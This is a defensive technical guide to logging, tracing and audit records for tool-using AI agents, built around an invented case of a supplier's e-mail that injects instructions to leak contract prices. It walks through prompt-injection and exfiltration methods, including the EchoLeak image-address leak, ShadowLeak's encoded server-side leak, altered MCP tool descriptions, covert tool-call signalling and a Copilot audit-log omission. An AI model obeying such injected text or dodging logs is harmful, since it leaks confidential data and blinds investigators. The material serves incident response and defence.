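### What stored agent logs lack

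In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing recordings of agents contain enough information to enforce a rule about approvals. They used three collections from security research. AgentDojo provided 6,899 runs in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, handled mail, banking, travel and chat tasks, mostly with an attacker's instruction planted in the material. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of tool calls that each look harmless alone, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour.

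The team ran the recordings through a monitor, a program that tests a sequence of events against fixed rules. No model took part. The five rules covered deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to devices or settings. All had the same form:

for every action a: risky(a) → approved(a) at some earlier point

The monitor raises a flag when a risky action has no earlier approval. But Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in the AgentDojo runs, and found them in only 6 of the STAC attacks and 2 of the R-Judge records. All of the collections gave the order of events, but none had timestamps. With so few approvals, the rules flag almost every payment and every outgoing message, and the researchers concede that a list of risky tool names would do the same job.

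In AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks. It also flagged 36 of the 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 38). Among attack-free runs of the banking tasks, it flagged 79 per cent, because those tasks legitimately involve paying bills. A team could use such flags to choose runs for human review, but not to block calls automatically.

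Better logging alone wouldn't have fixed this, because in AgentDojo the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. For comparison, the team examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle airline and shop customers and must ask before changing anything. In 52.5 per cent of them, the customer gave permission before the change. An approval field will stay empty unless the application asks someone for approval. All four collections come from laboratory tests, so we can't tell from them how many approvals companies record.

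The monitor raised fewer false flags when it could use more of the record. The team changed the payment rule to flag only payments to account numbers that hadn't appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The rule's false flags fell from 44 to 24 per cent, measured on only 25 attack-free banking runs, but its detection rate also fell, from 79 to 70 per cent. An attacker can undermine the new rule by planting a line that looks like an account record. One such line reversed the verdict in 94 per cent of the banking runs that the rule had flagged.

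The team then counted an account number as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line stopped working, and detection stayed the same. A log can support this check only if it links each tool result to the call that produced it, as the context record does for the supplier's e-mail and call A. The fix doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

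The team tested a similar rule for mail recipients. In the purchasing case, the rule would flag the outside address, which appears only in the text of the supplier's e-mail. It would miss a supplier who asked for the price terms to be sent to the address he normally writes from.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. Eight are the time, session, actor, any approval, tool, action, object and recipient. The other four are the source of the data, its trust domain (which separates trusted sources from untrusted ones), and the state of the target before and after the call. The two state fields matter most when a call changes stored data. If an agent overwrites a supplier's bank details, the company needs the old account number to restore them.

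### From the user to the target system

The employee asked the assistant for a summary, and the assistant logged in to the mail server as `svc-assistant`, a service account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The company uses this account for all staff, so the mail server's log lists the same sender for the leaked price terms and for the colleague's harmless message to the accounts department. An administrator who finds the leak in the log can't tell which employee's request led to it.

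The log would be more misleading if the assistant used the employee's own login, because it would show that the employee had mailed the price terms. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that no downstream log can distinguish such an action from the person's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log agents' calls as the user's own.

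A delegated token solves the problem by identifying both the employee and the assistant. A token is a signed string that a login system issues and other systems accept as proof of identity. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging tokens. The assistant obtains a token for the employee and exchanges it at the login system for a second one. The new token has a `sub` (subject) field for the employee's identity and an `act` (actor) field for the assistant's. The mail server can verify the signature and log both identities.

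Many older systems accept only a plain account. With these, the harness can pass the session identifier in a field that the target system logs, such as a message header. A responder who finds session 881 in the mail server's log can then look up the employee in the application's log. This evidence is weaker than a token because the identifier is unsigned, so a compromised harness can send any text in its place.

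| How the assistant connects | Actor in the mail server's log | What a responder can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own login | Employee 2291 | Wrongly suggests that the employee sent the mail |
| Shared service account | `svc-assistant` | The assistant sent it, for an unknown user |
| Shared account plus session identifier | `svc-assistant`, session 881 | The user, with the help of the application's log |
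| Delegated token | Employee 2291 through purchasing-assistant | Both, from this log alone |

The model's provider is a target system too. *Part 2* (Singh and Nagdev, 2025), a Microsoft post on security logging in application code, shows how to attach the user's ID, network address and application name to each call to a model on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's monitoring then includes these details in any alert about a suspected prompt injection. Without them, the alert gives only the cloud resource, the time and the severity.

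If a field name is misspelled, the detail goes missing without an error, so developers should check that it arrives. The post's sample code, offered as a sketch, also reads the user's ID from a login token without verifying the signature. Unless another component has verified the signature, a user could put someone else's ID in the log. Singh and Nagdev rightly warn against logging the tokens, since anyone who can read the log could reuse them. A fingerprint of the token is enough to match entries.

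Even a complete chain of identities begins with the employee, not the supplier who wrote the instruction. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) attributes an injected action to the delegation under which it ran, meaning the authority a user gave the agent for a job. This attribution does not establish whether the user wanted the action, so the responder has to return to the context record to find out.

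### Joining the application's record to the target's log

The mail server writes its own log, which the harness can't edit. Comparing that log with the application's record tests whether the record is true, provided that the entries share an identifier. An e-mail normally carries a message ID, which the sending software can set and mail servers commonly log. For call C, the harness set it to `5521-C-1@assistant.example`. A scheduled job can search the mail server's log for that string and copy the details into the `effect` part of the record. With other systems, the harness can send its own call ID or save the request ID that the target returns.

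Matching by time or by trace is a poor substitute. Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, give an example of two document reads, a chat search, a chat post and a document write within a short period, each with its own trace. Grouping these actions by time gives one job, by tool two, and by trace five. All three groupings fit the log, so responders can't tell from it which is right.

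When Mishra and Sharad simulated jobs with parallel lookups in several systems, grouping by trace recovered a median of 6 per cent of the actions in a job. It recovered all of them in another simulation, where each job happened to produce a single trace. With an identifier for the delegation, responders don't have to guess which actions belong together. The identifier and the other fields that Mishra and Sharad add make each event 247 bytes longer.

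When the two logs disagree, the kind of mismatch suggests where to look.

| Application's record | Target system's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | No entry | The tool reported a false success, or the target's log is incomplete |
| Timed out | One entry | The action took effect although the application reported a failure |
| Sent once | Two entries | The software retried, or the harness used one approval twice |
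| One recipient | Two recipients | Software between the harness and the mail server changed the message |
| No record | Entry for `svc-assistant` | Someone used the account outside the harness, or the harness failed to log the call |

Differences in clocks, time zones and retention periods can produce false mismatches, so responders should rule these out first. The most urgent mismatch is a message from `svc-assistant` with no matching application record, because someone may have stolen the account's password. Responders can find such a message only by starting from the mail server's log and checking its entries against the application's records.

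In Mishra and Sharad's design, a gateway between agents and tools writes the records, though they acknowledge that it can't record calls that bypass it. When a call passes through without a known delegation, the gateway writes "unbound" or "unknown", so a responder can distinguish that call from one whose record is missing.

### Sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and tools. Suppose the purchasing assistant leaves all correspondence to a mail agent. The mail agent opens a new session, 902, so a search for session 881 no longer finds the message with the price terms. Retries can also split a job across sessions. Mishra and Sharad therefore give each delegation its own identifier and a pointer to the delegation it came from. A responder can follow the pointers from the message back to the employee's request, or list every action that any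 sub-agent took under that request.

The log also has to show which permissions the assistant passed on. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts a broker between agents and tools. At each hand-over, the broker issues a new short-lived token that allows only the sub-task and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker adds the chain of delegations to the log with every tool call. In the RFC 8693 format, each hand-over wraps the previous `act` field in a new one, so the current actor is outermost:

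```
sub     employee 2291
act     mail-agent
        act     purchasing-assistant
```

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness checks that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the delegating agent's. Without this check, if a purchasing assistant may not write to outside addresses but a mail agent may, an injected instruction can get around the restriction by making the purchasing assistant delegate to the mail agent. A responder can recognise this only if the log records both agents' permissions at the time of the delegation.

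There is little research on the authority behind tool calls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers under identity and credential delegation.

### Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

Many harnesses call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools on separate servers. Chen and colleagues note that outside parties write and distribute many of these servers, and that some may be untrustworthy. If the purchasing assistant sent mail through an MCP server, that server might log in to the mail system with yet another account. The harness should therefore log the MCP server's address, publisher and version with each call, along with the identity the harness presented to that server.

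The MCP server also supplies the tool descriptions that the model reads, and its operator can change them at any time. A new sentence in the description of `send_mail` telling the model to copy every message to a certain address would work as a prompt injection, even without an e-mail from the supplier. The company's own version numbers would stay the same because its developers would have changed nothing.

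To catch this, the harness can fingerprint each description when someone approves the tool, and check the fingerprint whenever it reloads the description. If the fingerprints differ, it should log the change as a separate event, save both texts, and withhold the tool until someone approves the new description. Chen and colleagues' sample manifest, a file listing a server's tools and the permissions they need, adds the publisher's digital signature. The signature lets the harness detect changes made by anyone other than the publisher, but the publisher can still sign a harmful description.

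A fingerprint of a tool's description doesn't detect changes to the program behind it. The operator could leave the description unchanged and have the program add a hidden recipient to every outgoing message. The mail server's log would then show a recipient missing from the application's record.

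## Recording data that crossed trust boundaries

The tool-call record shows that a message with the price terms went to an outside address, but not whether data also left by another route or in another employee's session. To find out, the company needs a record of every point where data entered or left the assistant, including those where the model called no tool.

### The crossings

In a July post on its defences against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, e-mails, shared documents and tool results as routes by which injected instructions can reach a model, along with images, audio and video for models that accept them. The post also describes how data can leave through images and links in the answer and through tool calls. Data can also leave through memory that other sessions can load and through calls to the model's provider, two routes that are easy to overlook.

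Whenever data crosses a trust boundary, the harness should log the time, the session, the source or destination, and a fingerprint of the content. The table lists what else to record.

| Direction | Crossing | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| In | Web page | Full address, any redirects, and the text as the model received it |
| In | E-mail | Message ID, sender, and whether the sender is outside the company |
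| In | Uploaded file | Who uploaded it, and the text that the harness extracted from it |
| In | Tool result | The call that produced it, and who operates the tool |
| In | Shared memory | Entry, author, and the message it came from |
| Out | Answer | Text as the model wrote it, the channel, and who can read that channel |
| Out | Links and images | Every full address in the answer, and whether the user's software loaded it |
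| Out | Tool arguments | Exact values, and the recipient or target system |
| Out | Memory write | Entry, its sources, and which users' sessions can load it |
| Out | Call to the model provider | Provider, account, region, request ID, and the pieces of context sent |

The harness should save the answer before the user's software displays it. An image in an answer is a short piece of code containing a web address. The software replaces the code with a picture or an empty frame, so a screenshot or a copy of the displayed text would lack the address.

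The last row covers a transfer the company has agreed to. In the purchasing request, the third model call sent clause 8 of the contract to the model's provider just over half a second before the mail server received it. If an intruder later breaks into the provider's systems, the company will need a list of the documents it sent there.

Some leaks contain no company text. Microsoft describes a covert channel in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant calls a tool. For example, the supplier's hidden instruction could tell the assistant to open a page on his website only if a competitor charges less than 10 euros. The page's address contains no data, but the supplier learns from a visit that a competitor is below that price. A responder could recognise this leak only by reading the instruction together with the list of tool calls.

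### Labels for trust and sensitivity

A list of crossings is easier to search if each piece of content has a trust label and a sensitivity label. The trust label shows whether the content comes from a source the company trusts, and the sensitivity label shows how closely the company guards it. Security researchers call these properties integrity and confidentiality.

The harness also has to label text that the model derives from several sources, such as a summary. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. The derived text d therefore takes the lowest trust and the highest sensitivity of its inputs x₁ to xₙ:

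trust(d) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

sensitivity(d) = max(sensitivity(x₁), …, sensitivity(xₙ))

Suppose the manufacturing company uses two levels of trust (trusted and untrusted) and two of sensitivity (internal and confidential). The labels for the purchasing request change as follows.

| Model call | New in the context | Label of the new content | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
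| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, history, employee's message | Trusted, internal | Trusted, internal |
| 2 | Supplier's e-mail | Untrusted, internal | Untrusted, internal |
| 3 | Clause 8 of the contract | Trusted, confidential | Untrusted, confidential |

The model's request to send mail came from the third call, so the harness labels it untrusted and confidential. Together, these labels mean that an outsider could have influenced a step that had access to confidential data. A responder can search the log for outgoing messages with both labels without knowing about the supplier or the wording of his instruction.

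The log should record each source's own label as well as the combined one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also applies the rule to tool calls. The model wrote its search query after reading the supplier's e-mail, so under this rule the contract clause that the search returned also counts as untrusted. If the log contained only the combined label, a responder might suspect that someone had tampered with the contract.

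Costa and colleagues also describe labels that consist of sets of people. The sensitivity label is the set of people allowed to read a text, and a text derived from several others gets the intersection of their sets. If purchasing, legal and accounts may read the contract, and purchasing and management may read a note on negotiating tactics, only purchasing may read a summary of both. The trust label is the set of people who could have written the text, and a derived text gets the union. Once the supplier's e-mail is in the context, the trust label on everything the model writes includes the supplier, so an investigator can use the label as a list of suspects.

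Shah and Kathrotia measured how much such links and labels help. They ran an agent's harness through 120 sequences with deliberate faults, such as a planted instruction or a dropped condition, and tried to trace each failure to the step that caused it. They found the right step in 98.3 per cent of cases with the full record, and in 48.3 per cent without the identifiers, fingerprints and labels that tie each piece of content to its sources. They designed both the faults and the record, so the gap may differ in real incidents.

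### Enforcing the labels, and what it costs

Labels can also stop an action before it happens. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which attaches labels to everything an agent handles and checks them before each tool call. They give two example rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted.
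- The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The message with the price terms breaks both rules because the supplier's e-mail had made the context untrusted and the outside address isn't among the contract's permitted readers. FIDES would block the call even if the model had been deceived.

The drawback is that FIDES would refuse the colleague's harmless message to accounts, even though the employee had explicitly ordered it. The message satisfies the rule about recipients, because accounts may read the contract, but it fails the rule about trust, because the other supplier's e-mail was also in the context.

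Summaries have the same problem. If the assistant summarises nine internal reports and one web page, the whole summary is labelled untrusted, including sentences that come only from the reports. Everything the assistant later writes with the summary in its context is also labelled untrusted. In a company whose staff mostly use the assistant for outside mail, nearly every session would get the same label, so the label would be of little use for sorting sessions.

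The company could drop the trust rule for mail to its own staff and keep the recipient rule. Costa and colleagues point out that the recipient rule alone doesn't prevent an injection but limits the damage, because data reaches only people who are allowed to read it. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send false figures to the accounts department.

FIDES can also store an untrusted tool result in a variable outside the main model's context and give the model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and summarises it. The main model's context stays trusted, so the main model can still send mail. The harness can also restrict the second model to a fixed form of answer. If it can answer only "yes" or "no", the supplier's e-mail can influence the main model by at most one bit. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material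 separately, or tracking the source of each claim in a summary.

Variables make logging harder because the main model can attach a document to a message by naming its variable, and the document then leaves the company without ever entering that model's context. The log therefore has to include each variable's content, every call in which the harness used it, and the second model's context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, where it stopped every planted attack when given suitable rules. Under those rules, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. Both models date from 2024. With the rules switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. The protection relies on correct labels, which developers must supply.

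FIDES has been available as an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework since May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), it records the labels and the decision for each call, which gives investigators evidence. But it treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so if developers forget to label a tool that fetches web pages, the log will describe an attacker's page as trusted. An additional field could record whether a developer chose the label or the software applied it by default.

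### EchoLeak: data that left in an answer

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's e-mail, files and chats to answer questions. They named it EchoLeak, and it is tracked as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

An outsider sent an employee an e-mail whose instructions read as if they were meant for a human. The employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, and Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with internal material. The instructions made Copilot put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything. Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved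 Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

| What crossed | From and to | Record that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's e-mail | Outside sender to Copilot's context | Retrieved items, with the sender and an untrusted label |
| Internal data | Company's files and mail to the same context | Retrieved items, with their sensitivity labels |
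| Image address with data in it | Copilot's answer to the browser | Answer as the model wrote it |
| Request for the image | Browser to Microsoft's service to attacker's server | Full address requested, and the service's log of where it forwarded the request |

A network log that lists only domain names would have shown a browser contacting Microsoft, which is routine in a company that uses Microsoft 365. The sources cited in the answer would not have helped either, because Ravia reports that the e-mail could instruct Copilot never to refer to it. Responders therefore also need a record of what the assistant retrieved. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts of the flaw, classes this concealment as a failure of logging and monitoring and recommends logging prompts, sources and outgoing data.

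EchoLeak also shows a limit of the FIDES rules described above. Costa and colleagues check labels before tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, though they note that a harness can check answers too. It should do so when answers can contain images, because displaying such an answer can send data out.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, and the entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, also lists no exploitation. Because Microsoft runs Copilot's harness, customers couldn't have added the missing records and had to rely largely on Microsoft to find out whether anyone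 had used the flaw against them.

### ShadowLeak: data that left from the provider's servers

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security vendor Radware in September 2025, describes a flaw in ChatGPT that, unlike EchoLeak, did not involve the employee's browser, which a company can monitor. The flaw affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends several minutes gathering information from the web and from the user's connected accounts, such as Gmail.

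Again, the attack began with an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on recent mail, the agent read the e-mail, collected personal data from other messages, and opened a web address containing that data. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the data reached the attacker without passing through the user's computer or the company's network. The company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers therefore had nothing to record.

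The company's logs could therefore have been complete and still not shown the leak. The mail service might have recorded that ChatGPT read certain messages, but the user had asked it to read messages. To see the leak, responders would have needed OpenAI's log of the pages the agent opened, with the full address and session for each. Radware advises companies to log every action an agent takes, including who did what and why. When the agent runs on a provider's servers, a company can do this only if the provider supplies the records, so it should settle that with the provider before connecting a mailbox.

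Even with the full address, a responder might have missed the data, because searching OpenAI's log for an employee's name would have returned nothing. Radware found that the agent wouldn't put plain personal details in the address, but would include them after encoding them. With this change, the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the report was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

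### How many documents the breach exposed

Suppose the supplier in the invented case sent his e-mail to employees across the company, and the lawyers want to know which of the company's 12,000 documents he may have obtained. A responder can narrow the list if the logs record the data that crossed trust boundaries in both directions.

1. The retrieval records show that the assistant read the e-mail in 40 sessions.
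2. The records of outgoing data show that 9 of these sessions then sent something out of the company.
3. Up to the last outgoing transfer in each session, the contexts of the 9 sessions held 23 distinct documents. A contract that appeared in several sessions counts once.
4. Text from 4 of the 23 documents appears in what the sessions sent.

The number of documents exposed, N, therefore lies between two bounds:

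4 ≤ N ≤ 23

The lower bound counts the documents whose text the responder has found in the outgoing data. The upper bound counts every document the model could have drawn on, which fits Ravia's account of EchoLeak, where anything in Copilot's context could have leaked. The 19 documents counted only in the upper bound have connections to the messages that resemble what Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent records, call candidate links. Content could have flowed from these documents into the messages, but nobody has established that it did.

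Without retrieval records, the responder doesn't know what the contexts held. The assistant could search all 12,000 documents, so as many as 12,000 may have been exposed. At ten minutes per document, a lawyer would need 2,000 hours to review them all, compared with under four hours for 23. If the company had retrieval records but no records of outgoing data, the responder would have to count the documents in all 40 contexts.

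These figures cover only the document store. The nine contexts also held e-mails, chat messages and perhaps memory entries, and the responder has to count those the same way.

### Why text matching finds only the minimum

A model can easily pass on the content of a document without its wording, so a document isn't necessarily safe just because a search of the outgoing messages finds none of its text. If the contract sets a price of 14.20 euros, the message might say "a little over fourteen euros apiece" or give the price in another language, and a search for the contract's wording would find neither.

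Encoding also defeats the search. In base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, "14.20 EUR" becomes "MTQuMjAgRVVS". A responder who recognises the encoding can decode the message and then search it. Searching the raw messages for the encoded string is less reliable, because base64 converts text in groups of three characters, and the same price produces a different string if it starts at a different position within a group. An attacker can also ask for an encoding he has invented.

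Matches can also make the count too high, because companies reuse standard clauses and a paragraph on late delivery may appear in hundreds of contracts. The responder should count a document towards the lower bound only if the matching text is distinctive, such as a price or a project name. Even then, the match shows only that the text left the company. One of the nine messages may have been a legitimate reply an employee had asked for.

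### What the upper bound assumes

The figure of 23 is only as good as the records behind it. It holds under five conditions.

- **The 40 sessions are all the sessions that the attack reached.** If the supplier also sent a reworded version, a search for the fingerprint of the first e-mail will miss it. The responder should search for the sender and the outside address too.
- **The log covers every way out.** The other 31 sessions drop out of the calculation only if nothing left through an image, a link or a request from the provider's servers. A session with no outgoing tool call could still have leaked data in the way EchoLeak did.
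- **The log includes every document the assistant could have sent.** This covers documents that a tool attached to a message by number, or that the harness kept in a variable, as well as those that a sub-agent read.
- **No text moved between sessions unrecorded.** The assistant may have saved part of a contract to memory in one session and sent it out in another that never retrieved the e-mail. The responder has to follow each memory entry written in the 40 sessions to the sessions that loaded it.
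- **The assistant's behaviour revealed nothing about other documents.** Costa and colleagues state that their labels follow direct transfers of data, but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. If the assistant searches for a contract with a certain competitor, finds none and then opens a page on the supplier's website, the supplier may learn that no such contract exists. No document was involved, so the count can't include one.

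When a condition fails, the responder can often widen the bound instead of abandoning it. If the harness lost the records of outgoing data for 2 of the 31 remaining sessions, the responder adds the documents in those two contexts to the 23. If the harness lost the retrieval records for one of the nine sessions, the bound rises to the number of documents the employee in that session could have reached through the assistant. In this company that is all 12,000, because the assistant searches the whole store for everyone.

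## What tracing standards and cloud platforms record, and what must be switched on

The responder could narrow 12,000 documents to 23 because the company had logged every retrieved document and every outgoing message. Tracing libraries and cloud platforms can supply some of these records, but at default settings most supply little more than a performance log.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares logging methods by where, what and how they log.

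- **Where:** at single calls to models and tools, across a whole run, or at exchanges between agents and other components.
- **What:** the agents' identities and state, inputs and results, runtime figures such as time and tokens, written reasoning, and permissions.
- **How:** through code built into the harness, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary outside it.

They found that methods commonly record inputs, results and runtime figures, but less often record reasoning or permissions. Most work inside the harness, and only a few also observe from outside it.

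A company needs logs from both the harness and the model provider. Logging code in the harness misses calls that a thief makes elsewhere with a copied key, and the provider's log doesn't record what the harness did with the model's replies.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces and other telemetry, with free software libraries that normally run inside the harness. Its conventions for generative AI give fixed names to the details of a model call, so different monitoring products can read the same trace.

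OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. Libraries should normally fill in required and recommended fields, but they record opt-in fields only if developers enable them.

| Span | Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only after opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested and returned, settings, token counts, conversation ID | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
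| Retrieval | Identifier of the document store | Search query, identifiers and relevance scores of the documents |
| Tool call | Tool's name and description, call ID | Arguments, result |

At the default settings, the trace of the purchasing request would show that the assistant searched the contract store and called `send_mail`, but not the contract's identifier or the email's recipient. Document identifiers are much less sensitive than the documents' text, but recording them is also opt-in, so a company that never changed the settings would again have 12,000 possible documents to consider.

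With all the opt-in fields switched on, the trace shows most of what the model read. The input messages must appear in the order the model received them, and each tool result contains the ID of the call that produced it, so a responder could trace the white text back to the mailbox read. The standard entry for a retrieved document requires only an identifier and a score, so developers have to add the document's version themselves.

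Other fields are missing regardless of settings. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of field names includes an agent's ID and version, but has no fields for the employee behind a request, an approval, the policy rule that allowed a call, or a trust label. Developers can add these as custom fields.

Automatic instrumentation can also miss whole tool calls because, as OpenTelemetry notes, application code often runs tools directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for calls the libraries don't cover. A library fills in the conversation ID only if it has one readily available, so a harness that manages its own history may have to supply the ID. For tools reached through the Model Context Protocol, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields such as the method called, the protocol version and the address of the resource.

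### Sampling and stored text

Many teams keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample still gives a good estimate of average response time, but it can leave out an incident entirely. If the company kept one trace in ten, it would on average have a trace for only about one of the nine sessions that sent data out.

A sampler that decides at the start of a span can't select for suspicious calls, because it has only basic details such as the operation, provider and model, and lacks others such as the recipient of an e-mail. Security records should therefore bypass sampling.

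For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the message text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. A library that supports this should pass on the text whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. But the specification has only a to-do note on how to write the reference, so each team has to design its own way to link spans to text. A mistake can leave the responder with messages that can't be matched to requests.

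Libraries may also let developers shorten long messages. The supplier's instruction came after the e-mail signature, so a limit on message length could cut the instruction and keep the harmless text. If the harness shortens anything, it should record the original length and a fingerprint of the full text.

### Unstable names

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", so names and levels can change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the AI-gateway vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. The field levels above come from the text before the move, so a team should check them against the version its library uses.

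Several attribute names have already changed. For example, `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. An alert that searches for an old name stops matching after an upgrade, which looks the same as there being no events to match.

Old and new names can also coexist within one company. OpenTelemetry tells libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep their old output unless developers request the latest version by setting the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Coverage also differs between providers. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, describes the library for OpenAI's models as the most mature, while community libraries cover Anthropic's models and Amazon Bedrock. The security log should record the library and convention versions so that responders know which names to search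 for.

### Amazon Bedrock

Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service get performance metrics, such as the number of model calls and tokens, through CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. An AWS blog post on Bedrock explains that customers have to enable the log of requests and responses themselves.

Amazon calls this model invocation logging. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* (September 2026 copy) describes a log that covers one account in one Region, Amazon's term for a geographic area. Enabling it in Frankfurt doesn't cover calls in Virginia, so an intruder with the right permissions could avoid the log by using a Region that the company doesn't use and has never configured.

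The log covers only calls made through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. Some of the same functions are also available through `bedrock-mantle`, and calls made there don't appear in the log. A developer could switch endpoints for an ordinary technical reason and stop the logging without touching its settings.

Each log entry contains the time, account, model, full request and full response. Because the harness resends the whole context with every call, the entry for the fourth call in the purchasing request would contain nearly everything: the supplier's e-mail, the contract clause, the model's request to send mail, and the result that the harness returned to the model. The entry doesn't prove that the mail server accepted the message, since that result is only the harness's report.

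Amazon automatically records the caller's identity, but the caller here is the harness, so every employee's request appears under the same role. To distinguish them, the harness can add tags, such as the session and the employee's ID, in the `requestMetadata` field. Amazon supplies the role itself, but anyone who holds the key can forge or omit the tags. A call under the harness's role without the usual tags is therefore worth investigating.

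The log entry includes requests and responses of up to 100 KB. Larger ones go to S3, Amazon's file storage, if the customer has provided a location there. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens. The purchasing request used 6,240 input tokens over all four calls and would fit, but a 100,000-token conversation would take up about 400 KB. A company that sends its log only to CloudWatch, with no S3 location, could lose its longest contexts.

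In the AWS guide *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, Bhatnagar calls invocation logging a best practice and suggests CloudWatch for alarms and S3 for copying logs to other Regions.

CloudTrail separately records which identity called which Amazon service and when, but not the prompt or the answer. If someone runs a model with a stolen key, responders can find the call in CloudTrail and the thief's prompts in the invocation log.

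Google's Vertex AI worked similarly in 2025. Google Cloud recorded administrative changes by default, but customers had to enable most data access records. A separate setting stored prompts and answers in a database table. Google changes its products often, so customers should check the current names and defaults in its console.

### Azure OpenAI and Foundry

Microsoft lets customers run OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure, and build applications around them in its Foundry platform. In an undated guidance page, *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents*, Microsoft tells customers to create a central log store, called a workspace, and then configure each AI service to send its records there.

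Each table in the workspace keeps its data for 30 days by default. Microsoft considers this too short for most investigations. It recommends 90 to 180 days of searchable data, and allows up to 12 years in total with cheaper long-term storage.

In the memory attack described earlier, the supplier's e-mail arrived three weeks before the assistant leaked the prices. If the company began to investigate ten days after the leak, the record of that e-mail would be 31 days old, and the workspace would have deleted it the day before, when it reached the 30-day limit.

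Under the same guidance, customers should enable request and response logging to capture prompts, completions and filter results. A request log may contain only the size, time and status of each request, so a team should send a distinctive test prompt and search for it in the workspace before relying on the log.

In a Microsoft post that also covers what the application should log itself, Singh and Nagdev are more cautious about logging text. They record the first 80 characters of each prompt, a fingerprint of the whole prompt, the length of the response and the result of the safety check. They advise against logging full prompts that contain sensitive data.

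These fields work best when the user is the attacker. For example, the same fingerprint from several accounts suggests that people are passing around a malicious prompt. In the purchasing case, the user's prompt was harmless, and its first 80 characters would contain nothing about the e-mail. The fingerprint also changes completely if an attacker changes one character.

Their sample code also deletes every empty field before writing the entry, so responders can't tell "none" from "unknown" in the log, a distinction the context record preserves.

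### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the 2025 audit gap

Microsoft runs the harness for Microsoft 365 Copilot and writes the audit records, which customers read in Purview, its compliance service. Each record identifies the user, the time, and the files and other items that Copilot accessed. Separate retention policies cover the text of prompts and answers, and Microsoft advises customers to configure these together with their logging to avoid gaps.

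In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman disclosed a flaw in Copilot's audit log. When an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's log normally listed the file. If the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, the log could omit it, even though Copilot had read the file and given its contents to the employee.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers that month. According to Korman, the company didn't assign a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, and told him it had no plans to notify customers.

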